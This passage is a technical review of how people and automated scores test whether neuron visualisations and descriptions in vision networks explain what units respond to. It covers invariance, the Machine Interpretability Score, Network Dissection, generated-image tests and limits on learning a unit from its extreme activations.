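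Optimised images were again less helpful than photographs for every network the researchers tested them on. The images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more helpful than those for any other network except GoogLeNet, but still much less helpful than photographs. The researchers left out the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make the images for them. To avoid favouring GoogLeNet, for which earlier researchers had tuned the settings, they chose the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit, making it as large as they could while the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

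The study that found no gain from scale could have missed small gains, because the researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of about ten percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice. The control experiment by Colin and colleagues also complicates comparisons between networks, because its baselines differ, at 60% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Subtracting these baselines from the networks' original scores of 83% and 80% gives 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order.

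Another reasonable way to correct for the baseline is to divide each network's gain by its largest possible gain. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and the transformer 46.4, so their shares were 0.58 and 0.57. The safest conclusion is that the two networks are about equally easy to interpret by this measure, which still doesn't support the idea that newer networks are easier.

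### Less extreme photographs

In all the results so far, the strongly activating photograph was among the strongest in the collection. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave people a harder task for two networks, the standard ResNet-50 and a version trained on 400 million images. They kept the same reference images but took the test photographs from less extreme parts of the ranking, such as the 99th percentile.

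A photograph at the 99th percentile activates a unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 others do, but when people were tested on such photographs, their accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and close to chance with optimised images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which the researchers tested only with dataset examples. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

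One could object that this change makes the task unfair. If a unit responds most strongly to one kind of thing and less strongly to another, reference images of the first can't prepare anyone for the second. The researchers replied that the activations have a single peak and tail off smoothly towards the high end, with no separate group of very strong responses. They therefore expected the photographs at the 99th percentile to reflect the same kind of behaviour.

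This reply is not fully convincing, because a smooth distribution of activations can still include several kinds of image. For the curve detectors, nearly all the strong activations come from curves, but many of the weak ones do not, and this change need not produce a second peak. People may have failed because the photographs contained something the reference images didn't show, but for someone who wants to describe the unit, that is as serious a problem as misreading the reference images.

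This result matters because a claim of invariance covers more than the images that activate a unit most strongly. A researcher who writes "dogs' heads in any pose" is predicting that many photographs will activate the unit strongly, including some far down the ranking. However, a photograph at the 99th percentile may produce much less than the 80% or 90% of the maximum activation that studies of invariance usually require. People might therefore predict responses just below the maximum better than this result suggests. Testing that would require choosing photographs by their share of the maximum activation instead of by rank.

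### Newer visualisation methods

Borowski and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one method of making optimised images. MACO has since done better than that method in an experiment by Fel and colleagues. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiment in more detail, reports that two versions of MACO helped about equally and that participants found the vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than ResNet-50 or VGG16. No group of participants saw photographs from the dataset, so the experiment does not show whether MACO images help as much as photographs do.

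Görgün and colleagues repeated their study of VITAL with 42 people, using four class outputs and nine inner units of ResNet-50 that they chose at random. VITAL again did better than earlier methods, which makes it less likely that their first result depended on a lucky choice of units. But participants rated how well a picture matched a word or a set of photographs rather than predicting an activation, so this result can't be compared directly with the 82% or the 92%.

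Other researchers have confirmed that people can find further examples of what excites a unit. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), people looked at pieces of images that strongly excited a feature and then had to find another such piece. The wrong options excited the feature only modestly, whereas those in the Tübingen studies came from the opposite extreme. People did well in all the layers tested. The image they had to find was the one that excited the feature most, so this result doesn't contradict the sharp drop at the 99th percentile.

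### Single units and autoencoder features

All three Tübingen studies showed people one unit at a time, even though a network may represent a feature as a pattern across many units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel replied that people did much better than chance, so looking at single units can't be entirely misguided. They accepted that this result does not rule out other ways of representing features.

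Some evidence suggests that single units are not the best choice. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that people find AlexNet's neurons harder to interpret than its principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used a task like that of Borowski and colleagues to compare neurons with features from methods such as sparse autoencoders. They concluded that testing only neurons can hide differences between networks, because some networks mix more features in a single neuron than others.

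Colin and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment on autoencoder features, covering six vision transformers. They asked people to describe features and also to click on the place in a new photograph where a feature would be most active. The clicking task offered no set of options, so people could not answer by elimination.

They scored each click using a heatmap of activation across the new photograph. A click scored 50 where the activation equalled the photograph's average and 100 at the peak. For example, suppose the average activation exceeds that of 60% of the pixels, and the participant clicks on a pixel whose activation exceeds that of 90%. By percentile, the click is three quarters of the way from the average to the peak, since (90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.75, so it scores 50 + 0.75 × 50 = 87.5.

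| Network | Training | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 86 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | ImageNet labels | 80 |
| CLIP | images with text | 80 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 80 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 |

The four networks in the lower rows are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and serve as a basis for many tasks. All four scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between these scores and how well the networks classified or segmented images, which agrees with the finding that scale alone doesn't help. Networks whose features were active in smaller areas of the image scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91, but with only six networks, many other differences could explain this.

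People can often locate an autoencoder feature, but their scores are a limited measure of understanding. The heatmap is an estimate of where the feature is active, and with a different method of making it, ViT-B's score fell from 86 to 74. A person who always clicked on the main object would probably score above 50 without understanding anything. The feature was also among the three most important for the network's decision about the new photograph, so nobody had to judge whether it was present. Everyone saw the optimised image, made with MACO, together with photographs and heatmaps, so the experiment can't show how much the optimised image contributed.

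*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller survey in which people also had to predict when a feature was absent. Sixteen people looked at images that activated an autoencoder feature, wrote an explanation, and then predicted its activations in other images on a scale from 0 to 2. Most people correctly identified the only two features tested as "branches" and "water", but the average correlation between their predictions and the true activations was only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water.

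The feature was inactive in six of the 20 images. Seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of these, and those seven had written the more detailed descriptions. With only two features and 16 people, this is weak evidence that a correct one-word label can omit details that people need to predict activations. "Branches", for example, doesn't specify whether bare twigs, thick trunks or blurred branches in the background count.

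In a simpler kind of study, people judge how alike a feature's images look. For *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of strongly activating images was more focused on a single thing. Their majority answers agreed with an automated score 79% of the time. This helps find units that respond to one kind of thing, but the participants did not have to predict how a unit would respond to a new image.

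### Testing whether viewers can state an invariance

In most of these experiments, people had to tell high activation from low, which a person can do perfectly without knowing anything about invariance. For example, the simple cell and the cell with unequal pooling have the same preferred image. Someone who has seen that image will choose correctly between vertical and horizontal stripes for both cells, but won't know that shifting the stripes by a quarter of a cycle silences only one of them.

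The experiment with covered photographs comes closer to testing whether people can predict invariance, because the correct answer is the change that reduces the unit's activation less. But participants only compared two changes, and did not have to judge whether either one left the activation about the same. Participants in the metamer experiments did not have to judge this either.

In a more direct test, people would predict the effect of a specific change. In one hypothetical design, researchers choose single neurons at random, find image patches that strongly activate each one, and alter each patch in one of five ways: shifting it, rotating it, shrinking it, changing its hue, or swapping light and dark. They then record whether the neuron keeps at least 80% of its original activation. Participants study pictures of the neuron, see a new patch before and after the change, and predict whether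 the neuron meets that threshold.

For each kind of change, the researchers select the trials so that the neuron passes in exactly half of them. Otherwise, people could score well by applying a general belief about networks, such as that colour rarely matters, to every neuron, whereas here such a rule will be right only half the time. Different groups of participants see a single preferred image, a varied set made with the method of Cadena and colleagues, a set of dataset examples, or no pictures.

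For some pairs of neurons the result is predictable. People who see only the preferred image cannot tell the simple cell from the cell with unequal pooling, so they will give the same answer for both. For a quarter-cycle shift, that answer will be right for one cell and wrong for the other, which gives a score of 50%. If people instead saw a varied set of images that each reach 80% of the maximum, a careful viewer could get both right, because the simple cell's set would contain only stripes within about 37° of the best phase (cos 37° is about 0.8), while the other cell's set would contain every phase.

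To test whether viewers can also put the invariance into words, the researchers would ask them to describe it in writing before making any predictions. A new group would read the descriptions instead of seeing the pictures, and answer the same questions. If the viewers did well and the readers did no better than chance, the viewers would have learned something from the pictures that their descriptions did not convey.

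The calculation by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel is a rough guide to how large a study must be. To detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks, they needed about 86 units with 30 answers for each. At 40 questions per person, that is about 65 people per group.

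## Scores of interpretability computed without people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released the responses from their comparison of nine networks to help other researchers build automatic measures. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) used these responses to develop the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), in which a computer does the participants' task.

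### A similarity measure in place of the viewer

The computer gets the same material as a participant: nine strongly activating images (E₊), nine weakly activating ones (E₋), and two new images, q₊ and q₋, of which q₊ activates the unit more. It chooses between the two new images using DreamSim, which passes images through several vision networks and takes the cosine similarity of the results. DreamSim's developers fine-tuned these networks to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

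Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between image q and the images in set E. Then

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋);

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋);

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the estimated probability of a correct choice, and the MIS is the average of p over 20 questions about the same unit. The researchers set α, the only free parameter, using people's results for 5% of the units.

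Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating images and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, and q₋ has similarities of 0.25 and 0.37. Then Δ₊ is 0.20, Δ₋ is −0.12, and the difference between them is 0.32. The paper gives α as 0.16, but multiplying the difference by 0.16 would keep every score below 0.66, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1. The reported scores go up to 0.99, so the calculation probably divides the difference by 0.16. In that case, p = σ(0.32/0.16) = σ(2) = 0.88.

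Comparing the new images with the strongly activating examples contributes 0.25 of the 0.32 difference, and comparing them with the weakly activating examples contributes the other 0.07. The computer can therefore answer partly by elimination, as people can.

The MIS predicts people's accuracy well. Its scores had a correlation with the human results of 0.98 when averaged over whole networks and 0.80 for single units. Each unit's human score was noisy because it came from only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that this noise would limit even an ideal measure to about 0.82. With two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, the correlation for single units was only 0.50 and 0.70, respectively.

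Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then made predictions about units nobody had tested. They selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and gave the usual task to 236 new people. Participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise it.

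### Seventy million units

The researchers computed the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from their worst units. Some networks had a separate group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

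Scores were fairly high in the first layers, dipped, rose through most of the network and fell again near the end. Wider layers tended to score higher. For convolutional and linear layers, the reported correlation between width and score is 0.94, but the researchers calculated it from the averages of five groups of layers, so it is weak evidence of how well width predicts the score of any one layer. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.91, but raised the score of a ResNet-50 layer from 0.85 to 0.92.

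As a ResNet-50 was trained, the average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell while accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise. Even before training, the score was above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, apparently because many units responded to colour. A score above 0.5 is therefore not evidence that a unit has learned anything.

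The MIS is objective in the sense that anyone who uses the same images and similarity measure gets the same number. It still depends on human judgement through the data used to fine-tune DreamSim and the value of α. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also warn that people could design networks that score well on the MIS but whose workings remain obscure.

The MIS can't detect a wrong description of a unit, because it doesn't use a description. It may also give invariant units lower scores. Suppose one unit responds to dogs in any pose and another only to dogs in profile. The first unit's images would probably look less alike, which would lower its score, even though "dogs in any pose" describes it perfectly.

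### Overlap with labelled concepts

An older method, Network Dissection, gives each unit a description from a fixed list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled the Broden dataset, in which people had labelled objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. A computer added labels for 11 colours.

For each channel, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and marked the pixels above this level. They then measured how well the marked area matched each concept, using intersection over union:

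IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

M(x) is the set of marked pixels in image x, L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and vertical bars denote the number of pixels in a set. The sums are over the images with labels of the relevant kind.

Suppose there are two images. In the first, the channel is active at 20 pixels and a dog covers 30, with 10 in common, so the union is 40. In the second, the channel is inactive and a dog covers 10 pixels, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 10. The IoU for "dog" across both images is 10/50 = 0.2.

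Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04. A channel marked as active at 0.5% of pixels can't have an IoU above 0.05 with a concept that covers 10% of them, so this threshold is stricter than it seems. Using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Their most important result came from replacing the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of them, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. This is good evidence that, at least in this network, studying single channels is more informative than studying arbitrary mixtures of them.

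Colours and textures were most common in early layers, and more objects and parts appeared in later ones. ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. GoogLeNet came first in the MIS, which measures something different. The MIS averages over units, while Network Dissection counts the different concepts in a layer, which gives layers with more channels an advantage. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of concepts rose.

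The two methods also give different results during training. In an AlexNet trained to recognise places, detectors of objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps, or roughly one pass through the training images. In the ResNet-50, the MIS was already at its peak by then. The networks and data differ, but the difference in timing fits the suggestion that the early peak comes from simple features.

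Although the overlap calculation is objective, it relies on a subjective list of concepts. A channel that detects something Broden has no label for scores badly, however clear its function is. Bau and colleagues asked people whether the method's labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most, counting only units that people could interpret. The labels fitted 71% of these units in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels written by people. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units passed the threshold, and that the method doesn't test whether the network uses a unit for the concept it matches.

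The Network Dissection score partly reflects invariance, because dogs that fail to activate a channel lower its score. If a channel responds only to dogs in profile, and these make up half the dog pixels, its IoU with "dog" can't exceed 0.5. But that is still far above the threshold of 0.04, so the channel gets the label "dog". The list has no more accurate label, because it has no entries for poses, and Bau and colleagues deliberately merged labels that differed only in position, such as "left" and "top".

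### Descriptions tested with generated images

Newer methods can describe a unit in any words. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes two of them. MILAN is a small network that writes captions for the images that activate a unit most. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate new images and edit existing ones. Editing could be very useful for studying invariance, because the agent could change the colour of a dog and leave everything else the same.

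Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed a common test for such descriptions. The researchers generate images from a description and compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on a control set of photographs. The first of two scores, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph. A perfect score is 1, and a useless description should get about 0.5. The second score is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control set.

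Kopf and colleagues checked the test on class outputs, where the right description is known. Correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones between 0.44 and 0.49. For units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, descriptions from two methods that choose from a list of words or labels scored 0.95 and 0.96, while MILAN's scored 0.44. MILAN learned from descriptions written by people, and it often produces vague phrases such as "white areas", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Its low score could reflect the generator's limits as well as bad descriptions. All the methods did worse in earlier layers, whose features are harder to put into words.

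*LINE* turns this kind of test into a search. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model is then given the scores so far and proposes another concept, ten times in all. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and found that "weightlifting" produced a stronger response. The final descriptions for ResNet-50 had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for three earlier methods. *DEXTER* (2025) has a similar aim but uses gradients to adjust the generator's text prompt to increase the activation.

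*LINE* also tests its descriptions on existing images, where the results look much weaker. It uses SigLIP, a network that compares images with text, to measure how well each image matches a neuron's description. For ResNet-50, the correlation between this match and the neuron's activation averaged only about 0.08. This doesn't mean the descriptions are useless, because SigLIP's scores vary for many reasons unrelated to the neuron, but it does show that a description can produce strongly activating pictures and still be a poor guide to the neuron's response across ordinary images.

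Lad and colleagues' test for neurons in the visual cortex is more lenient than its high success rate suggests, because a V4 neuron passed if just one of its generated images exceeded the threshold. In one example, the description correctly identified an eye-like shape, and the generated images produced extreme responses even though they did not fully reflect the neuron's invariance to background colour. Lad and colleagues also had to adjust the position, size and rotation of the images because the descriptions often did not specify these correctly.

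### Shortcuts, and scores without descriptions

An automatic test can also give high scores for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an example from language models. In a common test, a language model reads a description of an autoencoder feature and judges whether the marked words in a text fit it. The texts that activated the feature usually had the strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked got 97.9% right, averaged over the two kinds of text, while the language models got 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct which words were marked, but a rule that only counted the marks, and so depended less on the reconstruction, got 96.9%.

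Chen recommends reporting each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the description, and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions. On texts cut at random places, one model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.01 when it had shuffled ones. Kopf and colleagues' test uses random class names for the same purpose with images. The low scores for random names show that generated pictures don't activate class outputs simply because they are generated, although this could still happen for units inside a network.

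Another response is to score features without describing them. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) argues that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can summarise it in a sentence. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026 as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*. Paulo and Belrose showed a language model five short texts, four of which activated a feature about equally strongly, and asked it to find the one that didn't activate it. They did the same task themselves for 56 features and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The language model's accuracy for each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

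The design covers the whole range of activations, which gives it an advantage over the MIS as normally used, especially for studying invariance. People's accuracy was 78% for the strongest tenth of activations, and the features were harder, but not impossible, to recognise at lower levels.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that needs less compute, with nearly the same formula as the MIS but a small network to compare texts. Its correlation with human accuracy was only 0.48, perhaps because it compared whole texts and gave little weight to the word that caused the activation. The MIS uses DreamSim, which compares whole images, so it may similarly underrate units that respond to a small detail.

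### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

A description can get a unit's invariance wrong in two ways. It can be too narrow, leaving out variations that the unit tolerates, or too broad, including variations that it doesn't. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, studied which scores detect these errors. In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

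| Description | Share of activating images that fit the description | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the IoU identifies "pet" as the right answer, because the first score can't distinguish it from "animal", which is too broad, and the second can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

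Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by taking the correct labels for a neuron and either removing half of them at random or adding as many wrong ones. A good score should fall in both cases. Five passed, including IoU and the ordinary correlation between labels and activations. One common method is to ask people whether a description fits the images that activate a unit most. It corresponds to the first score in the table, which never fell when wrong labels were added. The two scores that Kopf and colleagues use fell noticeably for only 53% and 60% of neurons when labels were removed.

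Tests with generated images have this weakness because they include only images that fit the description. If a unit responds to dogs in any pose and the description is "dogs in profile", every generated picture activates it and the AUC is 1. The score doesn't show that the unit also responds to dogs in other poses.

These tests can also detect the opposite error, a description that is too broad, but only if the generator produces enough pictures that fit the description and don't activate the unit. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs in profile and the description is "dogs in any pose". Pictures of dogs in profile always activate the unit more than the control images do, and pictures of dogs in other poses do so half the time. If half the generated dogs are in profile, the AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If nine in ten are, it is 0.95, which is also *LINE*'s average across all the networks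 it was tested on.

IoU and correlation have a similar problem with unusual cases. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs in profile, and 95 of the 100 dogs in a dataset are in profile. The description "dog" then gets an IoU of 0.95. The score falls only in proportion to how often dogs appear in other poses, and it doesn't show that pose is the reason.

*LINE* comes close to a better test, because its prompts specify different camera angles and lighting. But it averages the activations over all of them, whereas the hypothetical test of the fur description checks each angle separately. Checking each angle in *LINE* would require many more than five pictures per concept, and someone would still have to choose the angles.

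## Whether the pictures reflect how a network handles ordinary images

An optimised image and a photograph can both excite a unit strongly while producing quite different activations in the layers before it. In that case, the optimised image shows something the unit responds to, but not what makes it respond to photographs. For example, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimised for the face area in a model of the human brain. The image activated that area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did, but the paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

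In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check whether the pictures reflect how a network handles ordinary images. They also proved several theorems about how much one can learn about a unit from the images that activate it most and least.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues applied their check to class outputs of GoogLeNet, because it is clear what the output for "cat" should respond to. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should excite some of the same units in the layers before the output. If an optimised image explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite those units too.

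For each layer, the check compares two lists of activations using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly the lists order the neurons from most to least active. For n neurons without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a neuron's ranks in the two lists. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows an invented layer of five neurons, with each image compared with the first:

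| Image | Activations | Ranks | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 9, 6, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| Photograph of another cat | 30, 12, 15, 5, 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 0.9 |
| Photograph of an aeroplane | 6, 2, 4, 8, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1, 5 | 0.3 |
| Optimised image for "cat" | 20, 90, 70, 40, 10 | 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.4 |

The optimised image produces much higher activations than the photographs do, but this doesn't affect the result because only the order counts.

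Geirhos and colleagues then rescaled the correlations so that the typical similarity is 0 between photographs of different classes and 1 between photographs of the same class. In the example, the optimised image scores (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.17.

They chose ten classes at random and made ten images for each with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They left out photographs that the network mislabelled. Comparing every pair of photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample of the pairs.

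The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. In the layers where it was close to 0, an optimised image for "cat" resembles photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane does. Two other similarity measures gave the same result, and *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also reports that standard optimised images do badly on a version of the check.

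The rise near the end is only slightly reassuring, because the search kept changing the image until it activated the class output. The layers just before the output therefore had to respond somewhat as they do to images of that class.

### What a low score means

The optimised images might score badly just because they are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison between photographs using two other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO contains only photographs of things outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than the optimised images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary differences between collections of photographs therefore can't explain the low scores. The researchers acknowledge that the optimised images may still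 be unfamiliar in a more extreme way, but that would also make them a poor guide to how the network handles photographs.

A low score in the earliest layers is weaker evidence. Each list contains one activation for every neuron in a layer, and the largest has 802,816. If a cat moves to another part of the photograph, different neurons respond, so even two photographs of cats may have little in common in these layers. The two ends of the scale are then close together, and a small difference in correlation becomes a large difference in score. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the ends differed by less than 0.01, and accept that a good optimised image may differ from photographs in its simple features. The low scores in the middle layers matter more, because those layers respond to textures and parts of objects.

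The check can also lower an image's score for leaving out irrelevant things. If an output responds to animal faces, an optimised image of a face without the usual grass would correctly show what the output responds to, but it would score lower because it wouldn't excite the units that respond to grass. This probably doesn't explain scores near 0, since a correctly drawn face should still make the image more similar to photographs of the animals than a photograph of an aeroplane is. A fairer check could weight each activation by its relevance to the output, as Görgün and colleagues do when they make their images.

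An image that fails the check can still be evidence of invariance. If it excites the cat output as strongly as a photograph of a cat does, the output is invariant to the difference between them, however strange the image looks. Feather and colleagues' metamers for late layers are an example. But this invariance may never matter for photographs, and the image doesn't show which changes to an ordinary cat, such as a turn of the head, leave the output about the same.

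Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on only one network's class outputs, so the result may not apply to units in hidden layers. For the curve detectors, for instance, which are in a fairly early layer, tests with drawn curves and photographs support what the optimised images suggest.

### Images that pass the check

An image can pass the check and still mislead viewers. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One of its units responds to grass and not to cows, but its optimised image shows realistic cows on grass. The network would process this image much as it processes the photographs, so the image would pass, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. Dataset examples also pass, because they are photographs, and they can mislead viewers in the same way.

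*Feature Accentuation* presents a method whose images do pass. The search starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

f(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖,

where f is the unit's activation and a(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the early activations close to those for the photograph. The resulting images resembled photographs of the intended class even more than those photographs resembled one another. A moderate λ worked best. When it was too high, the later layers matched less well, and when it was zero, the images became more like ordinary feature visualisations.

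The method partly guarantees this result, because it starts with a photograph and favours images that keep that photograph's early activations. The images can also mislead. When the researchers started with a photograph of an iguana and maximised the output for school buses, features of a bus appeared, although the original photograph had strongly inhibited that output. They therefore recommend showing only the parts of the image that already mattered to the unit.

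The paper also tested whether people could use these images to predict activations when a photograph excites a unit for an unusual reason. People were right 58.4% of the time with these images, 55.9% with dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but it gives standard errors of about five points for each figure, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

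VITAL, the 2025 method of Görgün and colleagues, comes close to optimising for the check, since it matches the distribution of activations in several layers to that of real images. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, they measured a distance of 59 between its images and photographs, compared with 361 for MACO. However, this layer is near the end of the network, where Geirhos and colleagues found the most similarity even for ordinary optimised images. An older method, DeepInversion, had a lower distance of 36, although Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in its images of dog breeds.

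VITAL might also do worse on the check than expected because it ignores the positions of activations. The lists 1 0 0 and 0 0 1 contain the same values, so VITAL treats them as a perfect match, but their rank correlation is −0.5.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that the problem lies in looking for a maximum at all. The image that excites a unit most can be very unlike the images that normally excite it, as with Huszár's neuron for random noise, whose preferred image is plain grey. The paper proposes drawing a sample of images from

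q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βf(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose 90% of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. If each image is weighted by exp(β × activation), these groups make up 74%, 20% and 6% of the sample when β = 1, and 13%, 27% and 60% when β = 3. Maximising the activation would show only images from the last group. A sample is better for studying invariance because it includes images that excite the unit moderately, and common variations appear more often than rare ones.

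In practice, an image generator has to stand in for p(x). For each of 100 autoencoder features, four people and two AI models rated how clearly the images in sets of four shared a meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The people's ratings averaged 2.9 for the new method and 1.9 for MACO. These ratings don't measure whether the network processes the images as it does photographs. According to the paper, a preference for natural images can also hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

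### What the extremes of a function reveal

Better images might pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues prove theorems about a limitation that would remain even if the search worked perfectly. They treat a unit as a function f that gives every image x an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that feature visualisation finds the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with the activations themselves, f_min and f_max. Understanding the unit then means using this information to predict f(x) for any other image. They judge a prediction method by its largest error on any image.

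A person who predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, without looking at the images is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. The main theorem states that for many broad classes of function, no method can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit in such a class and any prediction method, there is another function in the class with the same extremes for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

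To see why, consider an image with a single pixel, whose brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two units:

A(x) = 0.04x + 1.92 · max(0, x − 0.5);

B(x) = 1.96x − 1.92 · max(0, x − 0.5).

| Brightness | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units respond least to black and most to white, with the same activations at each extreme. At mid-grey, A is almost inactive and B is almost fully active. Someone who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both units. A prediction of 0.5 for mid-grey is wrong by 0.48 for each unit, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues' proof uses a slightly more extreme pair. Halfway between the extremes, one function is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum, so the error is exactly half the range.

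The two units differ in their invariance. B's activation stays about the same from mid-grey to white, while A's changes from 0.02 to 1.

Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help, because both formulas are small neural networks with a cut-off at zero. Knowing that the activation always rises with brightness doesn't help either, because both do. The table summarises the theorems for different kinds of prior knowledge about the unit:

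| What one knows about the unit | Can one always predict its activation accurately? | Can one always tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its activation can't change faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
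| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

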